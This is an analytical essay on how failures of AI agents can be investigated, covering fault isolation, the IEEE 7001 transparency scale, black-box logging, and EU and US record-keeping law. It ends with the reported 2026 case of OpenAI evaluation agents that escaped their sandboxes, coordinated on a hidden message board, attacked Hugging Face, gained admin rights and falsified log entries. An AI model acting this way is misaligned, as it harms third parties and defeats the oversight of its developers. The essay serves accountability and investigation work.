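Sampath and colleagues also limit their approach to failures that cause a distinct change in the system's status, as when the pump's valve sticks at a definite moment and stays stuck. But a model that misreads a request usually has the same weights before and after, and its tendency to misread may date from training and show only on certain inputs. Under the counting conventions that Sheppard and Kaufman describe, an intermittent fault counts once, and a temporary fault caused by outside interference does not count. Those conventions suit a radio disturbed by electrical noise, but for an agent that goes wrong on one web page in a thousand, they would exclude many of the failures that most need an explanation.

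Sheppard and Kaufman also assume, when calculating isolation, that only one independent fault exists at a time, which keeps the arithmetic manageable. AI failures often break that assumption, as the combination of changes behind GPT-4o's flattery probably did. An agent might also obey a hidden instruction only because an update had weakened a filter and an edit had removed the confirmation rule. An investigator who named only one of these three causes would be correct but might leave the other two in place. A tester could plant faults in combination and accept only a diagnosis that names all of them, but the number of cases grows quickly. Thirty possible faults make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

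Researchers can train a known fault into a model, as they have done with hidden objectives, so that they have a correct answer to score diagnoses against. Electronics engineers use failure rates to choose a fair sample of faults, but nobody has comparable statistics on how often each kind of AI failure occurs in use. Until someone collects them, an isolation rate for an AI system will hold only for the mix of faults the testers chose. In the worked example, changing only the mix moved the rate by 17 percentage points.

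## IEEE 7001: graded transparency for accident investigators

IEEE 7001, *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE, 2022), grades an autonomous system by the evidence it provides for accident investigators, so an assessor doesn't need planted faults or failure statistics. The standard applies to software as well as machines, and its examples include care robots, medical recommender systems and chatbots. It includes economic harm, so it would cover the assistant that bought the projector.

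Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, explained the draft standard with Booth and colleagues in *IEEE P7001* (2021), before its approval. They define transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of some behavior, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Because recipients differ, the standard has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

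### The investigators' scale

Level 0 means that investigators get nothing. In the abbreviated version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published, the other levels are:

1. The robot has a recording device that captures the situation around it before and during an accident and can play it back. Designers can easily add one if the robot lacks it.
2. The robot also logs sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (what its motors and other moving parts did), with the date and time. Many robots had no such log in 2021, though building one is not technically difficult.
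3. The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes the robot's high-level decisions. Cars had a standard for event data recorders in 2021, but robots in general had none.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions. Recording them requires access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface doesn't normally expose.
5. The designers give investigators tools that help them visualize the log.

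The step to level 4 addresses a weakness of simpler recorders. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the event data recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why.

An assessor assigns a level by deciding whether the required property is demonstrably present, and does not score how well the log works. The abbreviated levels set no retention period or sampling rate, whereas the aviation rules specify 25 hours of retention. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a robot with excellent software for reading its log cannot reach level 5 unless it also records reasons.

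A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare statement of compliance misleading and want assessors to publish the grade for every group with the evidence for it. Their worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorized limbs and a chatbot that runs in the cloud:

| Group | Level | Evidence |
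|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that explains the risks and how to reduce them, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | Certification against a European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data logging system of the kind described at level 2 |
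| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

An earlier risk assessment found that RoboTED kept no event log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The grade of 2 is based on the assumption that the designers have since added one. The evidence doesn't mention a way to play back the scene, although grade 2 on a cumulative scale should require one.

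RoboTED's psychological hazards include a child becoming addicted to the toy or believing that it cares for them. Both could arise from conversation, and level 2 does not require the log to show why the chatbot gave a particular reply. For a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, the same paper specifies level 3 and considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the machine has few behaviors and does not learn. By that reasoning, designers of a toy with a chatbot should aim for the top of the scale.

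In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre doubted that assessors would always agree. They found that terms such as "detailed" and "appropriate" needed more precise definitions, and they thought it unclear how to assess the highest levels systematically.

### The ethical black box

The investigators' scale builds on the ethical black box, a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, which Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017. According to UWE's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, they proposed that the law require one in all robots and some AI systems. It would continuously log the system's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its inputs.

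*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the device, which could eventually supply the common format that level 3 requires. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. The box holds one record that describes the robot, one that indexes the log and a fixed number of operational records. When it is full, new records overwrite the oldest, which is how the cockpit voice recorder lost its recording of the San Francisco approach.

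*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) makes every field for what the robot sensed, did or decided optional, along with the robot's version number. Robots carry different sensors, which makes a long compulsory list impractical. But a log could follow the format exactly and contain little more than timestamps and checksums. Although the format makes a log readable, a separate rule must specify what the log records. Winfield called the draft incomplete and invited comments.

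### Staged accidents with robots

*Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 paper from the same project, described a plan to test the black box in staged accidents involving real robots. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. The organizers, like engineers who insert faults into a radar, would know what had happened, but the investigators would not.

In the first accident scenario, an elderly resident lies injured on the floor while a care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around. In a pilot in April 2022, two investigators inspected the scene, read the robot's log and interviewed five people. They correctly deduced the robot's role, although Winfield noted that the testimony was not always reliable. He withheld the details because the team planned to repeat the scenario. That July, two specialists in accident investigation and robot safety also reached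 the right answer, according to RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page.

In June 2023 the team examined the case of a robot dog that had begun to cause a young girl stress, partly because a virus had changed the robot's behavior. For ethical and practical reasons they staged only the investigation. The investigators again found the cause of the misbehavior.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest published account. It describes a scenario staged in February 2024 involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. A warehouse worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he quarrels with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work unsupervised, and a box drops on his face. The exoskeleton's black box recorded twelve values every second,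 including muscle activity, the signals that activated the elbow motors, and the position of each elbow.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which was evidence against a push, but they had low confidence in this conclusion because a fault that day had kept the muscle readings out of the log. An assessor who had inspected only the design would have found a channel for muscle data and might have passed the design. The published synopsis gives both men's versions without deciding between them, so there is no known answer for scoring a diagnosis of this part of the exercise.

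The investigators did better with the falling box. Every value in the log went to zero at the moment of Paul's accident, and they concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost all power. They were right, since the organizers had disconnected it. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence, yet they also report from the debriefing that an all-zero record could mean a fault in the black box. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a record that the robot is powered up and working. The paramedic's difficulty in moving Paul's rigid arm also pointed to the exoskeleton, but with a heartbeat the investigators could have settled the question from the log alone.

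The investigators had trouble understanding the log and wanted software that could plot trends or replay events. IEEE 7001 puts such tools at level 5, above the recording of reasons, although these investigators needed them to make sense of twelve columns of numbers. In retrospect, they would have read the log before interviewing anyone, but they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

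These exercises suggest that a black box helps, but there are too few of them to estimate an isolation rate. The investigators always had a log, so nobody knows how often they would have succeeded with witnesses alone. The care robot also ran a predefined program, which probably left fewer possible causes of an accident than a language model would.

An equivalent for software has developed more slowly. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes plans to simulate the investigation of a medical imaging system that misses diagnoses in several patients, but reports results only from the preparatory phases. *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents*, safety assurance guidance from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, tells regulators that investigators need both the data and the ability to interpret them, but lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

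### Grading a language model agent

An assessor can apply the scale before anything has gone wrong, which makes it attractive for a deployment gate. But its wording is meant for robots and fits the projector assistant less well at each step.

At level 1, the "situation around" the assistant consists of web pages, messages and tool results. A screen recording would miss text that a shop had hidden from human readers, so the system has to save each page as the model received it. These saved pages are also the assistant's sensor input, so levels 1 and 2 differ little.

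Level 2 separates sensor inputs from user commands. A prompt injection works because the model treats an input as a command, so the log has to record the source of every piece of text. Actuator outputs correspond to tool calls and messages to the user. The wording, written for robots, does not cover traffic between the model and the scaffold, so a level 2 log could omit a confirmation question that the scaffold lost.

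Level 3 assumes that the system makes identifiable high-level decisions. The draft standard for the black box gives each decision a four-digit code, which suits a robot that chooses from a list of behaviors such as "fetch drink" and "call for help". A language model has no such list, though a developer could log each tool call as a decision. But the model may have decided to buy the projector several steps before it called the payment tool.

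Level 4 is the hardest to apply. In a robot that follows explicit rules, the reason for an action can be the condition that triggered the rule. The nearest equivalent for the assistant is its chain of thought, which may not reflect what drove the purchase. The standard's definition of transparency covers only information that is neither false nor deceptive. An assessor cannot establish that by checking whether the log contains reasons, a test that a saved chain of thought would probably pass.

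Anthropic's investigators had what could generously be called a level 4 log of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and they still had to withdraw much of their first diagnosis. Their revised diagnosis depended on running the model again, but none of the five levels requires a developer to keep the model version that failed or to let an investigator run it.

The scale could accommodate some of this. The standard was planned as an "umbrella" for more specific ones, with updates expected as AI advanced. A version for agents could require the exact checkpoint, the full model input and a means of replay. An assessor could check all three by inspection, but that would not show whether investigators find the right cause.

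### Adoption and revision

There is little public evidence that IEEE 7001 has been adopted. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) discusses using the standard to assess existing systems or specify new ones, but this is academic interest rather than use by a manufacturer. IEEE also runs a certification program, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency, and presents 7001 as complementary to it. ISO (2022) lists a related standard on ethical concerns in system design, IEEE 7000, as an international standard adopted through a fast-track procedure. ISO appears not to have adopted IEEE 7001.

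No revision seems to be under way either. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and free to download, but in December 2025 its page showed no current projects for the working group, so the group was not developing the vehicle or healthcare variants that Winfield and colleagues had named as a sign of success. IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, and for 7001 that period ends around the end of 2031.

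The investigators' scale may have more influence through European standards. Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how well the draft standard covered each relevant requirement of the proposed EU AI Act, with 1 meaning full coverage. The draft scored 0.75 for record-keeping, but only 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for information to users. They found few other standards that specify what an AI system should log, such as its decisions and intermediate states, and recommended that European standards bodies explore ways to use the draft's logging material for the Act.

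## Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act and in US state law

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but from December 2027 the EU will make automatic logging a condition of selling many AI systems. The rule is part of the EU AI Act of 2024 and applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers systems that are products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. An assistant that buys office equipment falls under neither annex, so under this rule its maker could sell it without any log. California and New York have laws on the most capable models, but these cover incident reports and set no rules for logs.

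### Logging as a condition of sale

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification. It must also cover events that help the provider, the company that develops and sells the system, monitor it after the sale, and events that help the deployer, the organization that uses it, monitor its operation. Article 12 does not list explaining past failures as a separate purpose, although a log that serves the listed purposes would often help with that too.

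The logging duty in Article 12 gates deployment through the conformity assessment, which Article 16 requires a provider to complete before putting a system on the market. In the assessment, the provider must show that the system meets the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 12 is one of those requirements, so a system that cannot keep logs fails, however well it works otherwise. Its provider cannot truthfully sign the EU declaration of conformity or attach the CE marking, and cannot lawfully sell the system without them.

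For every use in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 has the provider assess its own system without a notified body (an independent organization that a government has authorized to assess products). The provider examines its technical documentation, according to Annex VI, and decides whether the system complies. A national regulator may disagree later, but nobody outside the company has to look at the log before the first sale. Neither the provider nor anyone else has to try to diagnose a failure from it.

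Article 12 gives a minimum list of events to log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. Such a system must record when each use began and ended, which reference database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. If the software fails to recognize a wanted person, there is no match, so the list does not require the log to include that person's image.

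For all other high-risk systems, the log must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". One provider of a hiring agent could argue that this requires logging the applications and final scores, and another could argue that it requires logging every tool call. The Act does not mention the system prompt, the chain of thought or the checkpoint.

### How long the logs last

Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have been enough for the office manager who finds the projector on a quarterly statement, but not for the earliest of the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic took more than six months to notice. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so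 a description of the design may still be available long after any evidence of what the system did is gone.

Both duties also cover only logs under the company's own control. Suppose a firm builds a hiring agent on another developer's model. The firm holds the scaffold's logs, but the developer may hold the only full record of the model's reasoning and of which checkpoint produced each response. The developer did not sell the hiring agent, so Article 19 does not oblige it to keep those records. Article 25 does require component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access they will give. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI), made breaches of that duty punishable by fines. A contract could therefore require the developer to keep and share the records, if the firm asks for this before it needs them.

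### Investigating a serious incident

Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a harm listed in the AI Act. The listed harms are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not cover near misses.

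Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but 10 days if somebody has died and two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article does not require the provider to find a root cause or publish anything.

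Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This helps preserve evidence, but the provider need not wait for permission, and the rule covers investigations, not scheduled updates. A developer that replaces a checkpoint every month could therefore destroy the best evidence of a failure. An explicit duty to save the checkpoint, system prompt and scaffold as they were at the time of the incident would prevent this, but Article 73 does not include one.

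Regulators have stronger powers to obtain records than to make companies create them. The Digital Omnibus generally puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The office can demand information, carry out inspections, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. It still cannot obtain information that nobody saved, such as the contents of a web page.

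### The new timetable

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed Articles 12, 16, 19 and 26, along with the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to products under Annex I.

Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026. The amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, supports that date because it postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 73 is outside that chapter. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, give the later dates. In practice the bank is probably right, because until the classification rules apply, it is hard to say which providers have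 a high-risk system to report on. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

That exemption could be large because it covers a whole type and model. A company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 may keep selling identical units without logging. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but companies and regulators may well argue over whether a new checkpoint is a significant change.

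For robots, these duties will often come from the EU's machinery rules instead of directly from the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, including those on log retention and serious incidents.

### What the logging standards name

European standards bodies are supposed to decide which events must be logged. A provider that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two logging standards. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that foundation to Article 12.

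Neither standard was finished in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, and a vote on an earlier draft had ended in February. DIN, the German standards body, already lists it with the year 2026 in its title. The European document went out for comment on May 28, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 as the planned publication date. Publication then would leave providers about six months before the first deadline.

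ISO/IEC 24970 covers the capabilities a logging system should have, requirements for recording events, and an information model, which is a common structure for log entries. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists its aims as operational monitoring, auditability, transparency and long-term oversight, with attention to security, privacy and performance. The public summaries do not list individual fields, but they describe the standard as meant for use with a risk management system. This suggests that a provider's own assessment of what could go wrong will influence what it logs. If so, the logs could have the same weakness as the Boeing 737 recorders, because a provider is unlikely to record the evidence for a failure it did not foresee.

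OpenTelemetry's conventions are more concrete. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, and it has published conventions for generative AI models and agents. They have no legal force, and in late 2025 the project still marked them as under development. A trace in this format consists of spans, each of which is a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. The conventions at that time compare with an investigator's needs as follows:

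| Evidence | Fields in the conventions | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Start and end of each agent run, model call and tool call, and which operation started which | Steps in the scaffold for which the developer created no span |
| Version | Provider, model requested, model that answered | A fingerprint of the exact checkpoint |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, random seed and others | The hardware and serving software that ran the model |
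| Identity | Names or ID numbers for the agent, conversation and tool call | Who authorized the task, and within what limits |
| Text | System prompt, inputs and outputs, if the developer switches them on | The origin of each passage, beyond broad roles such as "user" and "tool" |
| Tools | Name and description, with arguments and results if the developer switches them on | The state of the outside world before and after, such as a shopping cart |

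The optional fields matter most, but OpenTelemetry advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default because they can be very large and may contain personal data. With the default settings, the trace of the projector purchase would show a few searches and then a call to the payment tool, but not the manager's request, the shop's page or the model's reasoning. An injection, a misread request and an edited system prompt would all leave the same record, so they would form one ambiguity group.

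Even a trace with every field enabled may omit how people contributed to a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on work shared between people and AI, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for Article 12. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from supervision that never happened. In the projector case, the trace might not show whether the manager gave the assistant permission to pay, or whether she saw a request to confirm.

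### Incident duties for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules apply to systems with a particular purpose. General-purpose models, which underlie most agents, have been subject to separate obligations since August 2025. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to do so in Commitment 9. The code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission considers it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The commitment applies throughout the model's life cycle, including before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

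A signatory has two days to make its first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for other serious harm. The signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report is due within 60 days after that. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

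The report must set out the chain of events and include a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Companies also report related patterns from their monitoring, which may include data on near misses, though a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

This is the most demanding of the current duties to explain a failure, and it applies to the models whose failures are hardest to explain. But a company can submit an incorrect root cause analysis. Anthropic's first diagnosis of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, much of which it later withdrew, would probably have satisfied the code's description. The code does not require signatories to test a proposed cause by replaying the incident, or to keep the checkpoint so that others can.

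### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report is short and gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

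The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control over the model only if death or bodily injury results. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

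New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have made developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and keep those records for five years after a model's deployment ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

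| | Article 73 | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models | Large developers' frontier models |
| Latest date for a first report | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Account of the cause | "Necessary investigations" | Root cause analysis | Plain description of the incident | Plain description of the incident |
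| Records | Logs for six months, under Articles 19 and 26 | Incident documentation for five years | No duty to log | No duty to log |

New York's shorter deadline will get information to the state sooner, but it won't improve the diagnosis. A developer can report an incident within three days but can seldom find the cause in that time. Neither state makes a developer's ability to explain a failure a condition of releasing a model.

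### Gaps, and the case for lighter duties

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Zaheed Kara examined the legal response that September in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Californian officials said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, which often depends on death or injury. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law did not require an independent investigation or oblige the company to share the lessons with other developers.

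Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Existing rules already cover some of this: the Code of Practice applies to the whole life cycle, and California's report form includes a question about internal use. But both require reports only after serious harm or something close to it. A model that breaks out of a test and damages nothing may reveal as much about its failures as one that causes a disaster, and investigators are more likely to find the evidence intact.

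Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In aviation, bodies such as the NTSB conduct these investigations. In all four regimes in the table, the first account of an incident normally comes from the company whose model caused it, which has both the best evidence and the strongest interest in a mild explanation.

Better agent attribution would let a victim trace an agent's actions to the company behind it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent on July 16 and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21. The agent's name and number in an OpenTelemetry trace would not have helped Hugging Face identify the source, because they stay in the logs of whoever runs the agent.

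GovAI recommends that the law specify what data frontier developers must keep. Of all the recommendations, this one would improve investigability the most, because an independent investigator who arrives after the developer has deleted the data has little evidence to examine. It would also be fairly simple to draft, because the most important items are known: the checkpoint, the system prompt, the scaffold and the full trace.

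Companies already share some lessons voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

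EU lawmakers made the best-known case for lighter duties when they passed the Digital Omnibus. They found that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had created a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and that keeping the 2026 date risked a significant rise in costs. The burden would have been heaviest for smaller companies. A provider that has to log "relevant" events before anyone has defined which events are relevant may build an expensive system and then have to rebuild it. The law also replaced a planned compulsory template for post-sale monitoring with a voluntary one, so that companies could adapt monitoring to their organization.

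Broader reporting has drawbacks. If every near miss required a report, a small state office could receive more than it could read, and developers might test their models less thoroughly to avoid finding anything reportable. Engineers might also write less frankly about their mistakes if a regulator could use the text against them. To address this last problem, Kara proposes a trial of safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Full traces also contain personal data, so keeping them longer conflicts with privacy.

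These objections weigh more against some duties than others. The lack of a standard is a good reason to delay requiring a small firm that sells hiring software to log a detailed list of events, but a weak reason to let a large developer delete the checkpoint and trace of a run it already knows went wrong. A duty to keep those files would apply only after an incident and cover only a few files that already exist, and the company would not have to send them to anyone until an investigator asked.

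## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI kept the checkpoint and most of the traces, and let three outside researchers study the traces. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It was published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI had read the outside researchers' report and partly relied on it, but the researchers had not seen OpenAI's.

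### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs have no solution of the required kind, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

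On July 8, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other on Artifactory, an internal server they used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. One of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, and they copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

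About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

### How two companies found that they were investigating one incident

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

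On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual calls to an identity system. The calls came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and at first nobody connected the two. While following up on the alert, OpenAI's responders found an account on an outside storage service that agents had used to stage data and attack tools. The files there included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the storage account in its investigation, along with the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

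The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because several intruders can use the same stolen password, and OpenAI writes only that the match made a shared incident possible. The hostname and staging account are much less likely to have matched by coincidence. Each company held part of the evidence, and OpenAI had a reason to look for its part only because agents had set off an alert by doing something else. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone on July 19, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

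OpenAI had already missed several chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents brought the server down, and the security team replaced it, which cleared the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant.

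Replacing a compromised server is a normal repair, but it can destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, and its technical report gives April 20 as the date agents first wrote a file to that server.

### Measuring what was missing

The outside researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts (METR's word for traces), each with the full chain of thought from one agent's run. To estimate how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For about six more, it found the agent or script responsible but not the action itself, and for one it found neither.

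METR concludes that its set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. Some gaps arose when an agent's virtual computer reset and the recent part of the record was lost. An unknown share of transcripts also ended too early. By the usual statistics, 93 successes in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%. Even so, the figure measures log completeness, and no law or standard for AI systems yet requires such a measurement.

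An earlier round of the same check had used about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages in that round, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could match only three of those to an author in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held only roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided every ExploitGym transcript from the week that contained the board's address.

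The fuller set changed the findings. PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, turned out to be the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. The researchers had thought it was a stage of some joint project. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during its last visit, when it received the fuller set.

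The 90% figure refers to one message board over one week and, like fault isolation rates in electronics, depends on its denominator. Agents also exchanged files through other services. METR believes this was a small minority of their communication, but tracing messages from the board could not measure it. The copy of the board dates from July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them delete messages. METR saw attempts at deletion but none that succeeded.

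### Missing times and falsified entries

Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for individual actions. Without these, an investigator often can't tell which of two agents had an idea first, or whether an agent acted before or after another posted a message. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers did it themselves.

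Agents often learned the time in passing, for instance from a web server's reply. The researchers used these times as fixed points and estimated when the steps between them happened by spacing them evenly. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbors. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Because the fixed points tend to cluster, the test is a poor measure of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, half of them fixed points and half in between. The fixed points were accurate to within seconds and the others to within a few minutes.

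OpenAI evidently had exact times somewhere, since it could retrieve 20 of them, but not in a form investigators could use at short notice. OpenTelemetry's conventions include the start and end times of every tool call, so a developer could avoid this problem with little work by following them.

METR reports that agents had falsified some entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs. METR noticed only obvious, small-scale cases and could not rule out subtler ones. An aircraft can't rewrite the data in its flight recorder, but capable agents may be able to alter their logs, so developers should keep at least one copy where the agents can't reach it.

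### AI analysts as investigators

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and three people could not have read them in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, traced messages to their authors and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that this used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to the model), or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI covered. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few regulators or victims could count on a budget like that.

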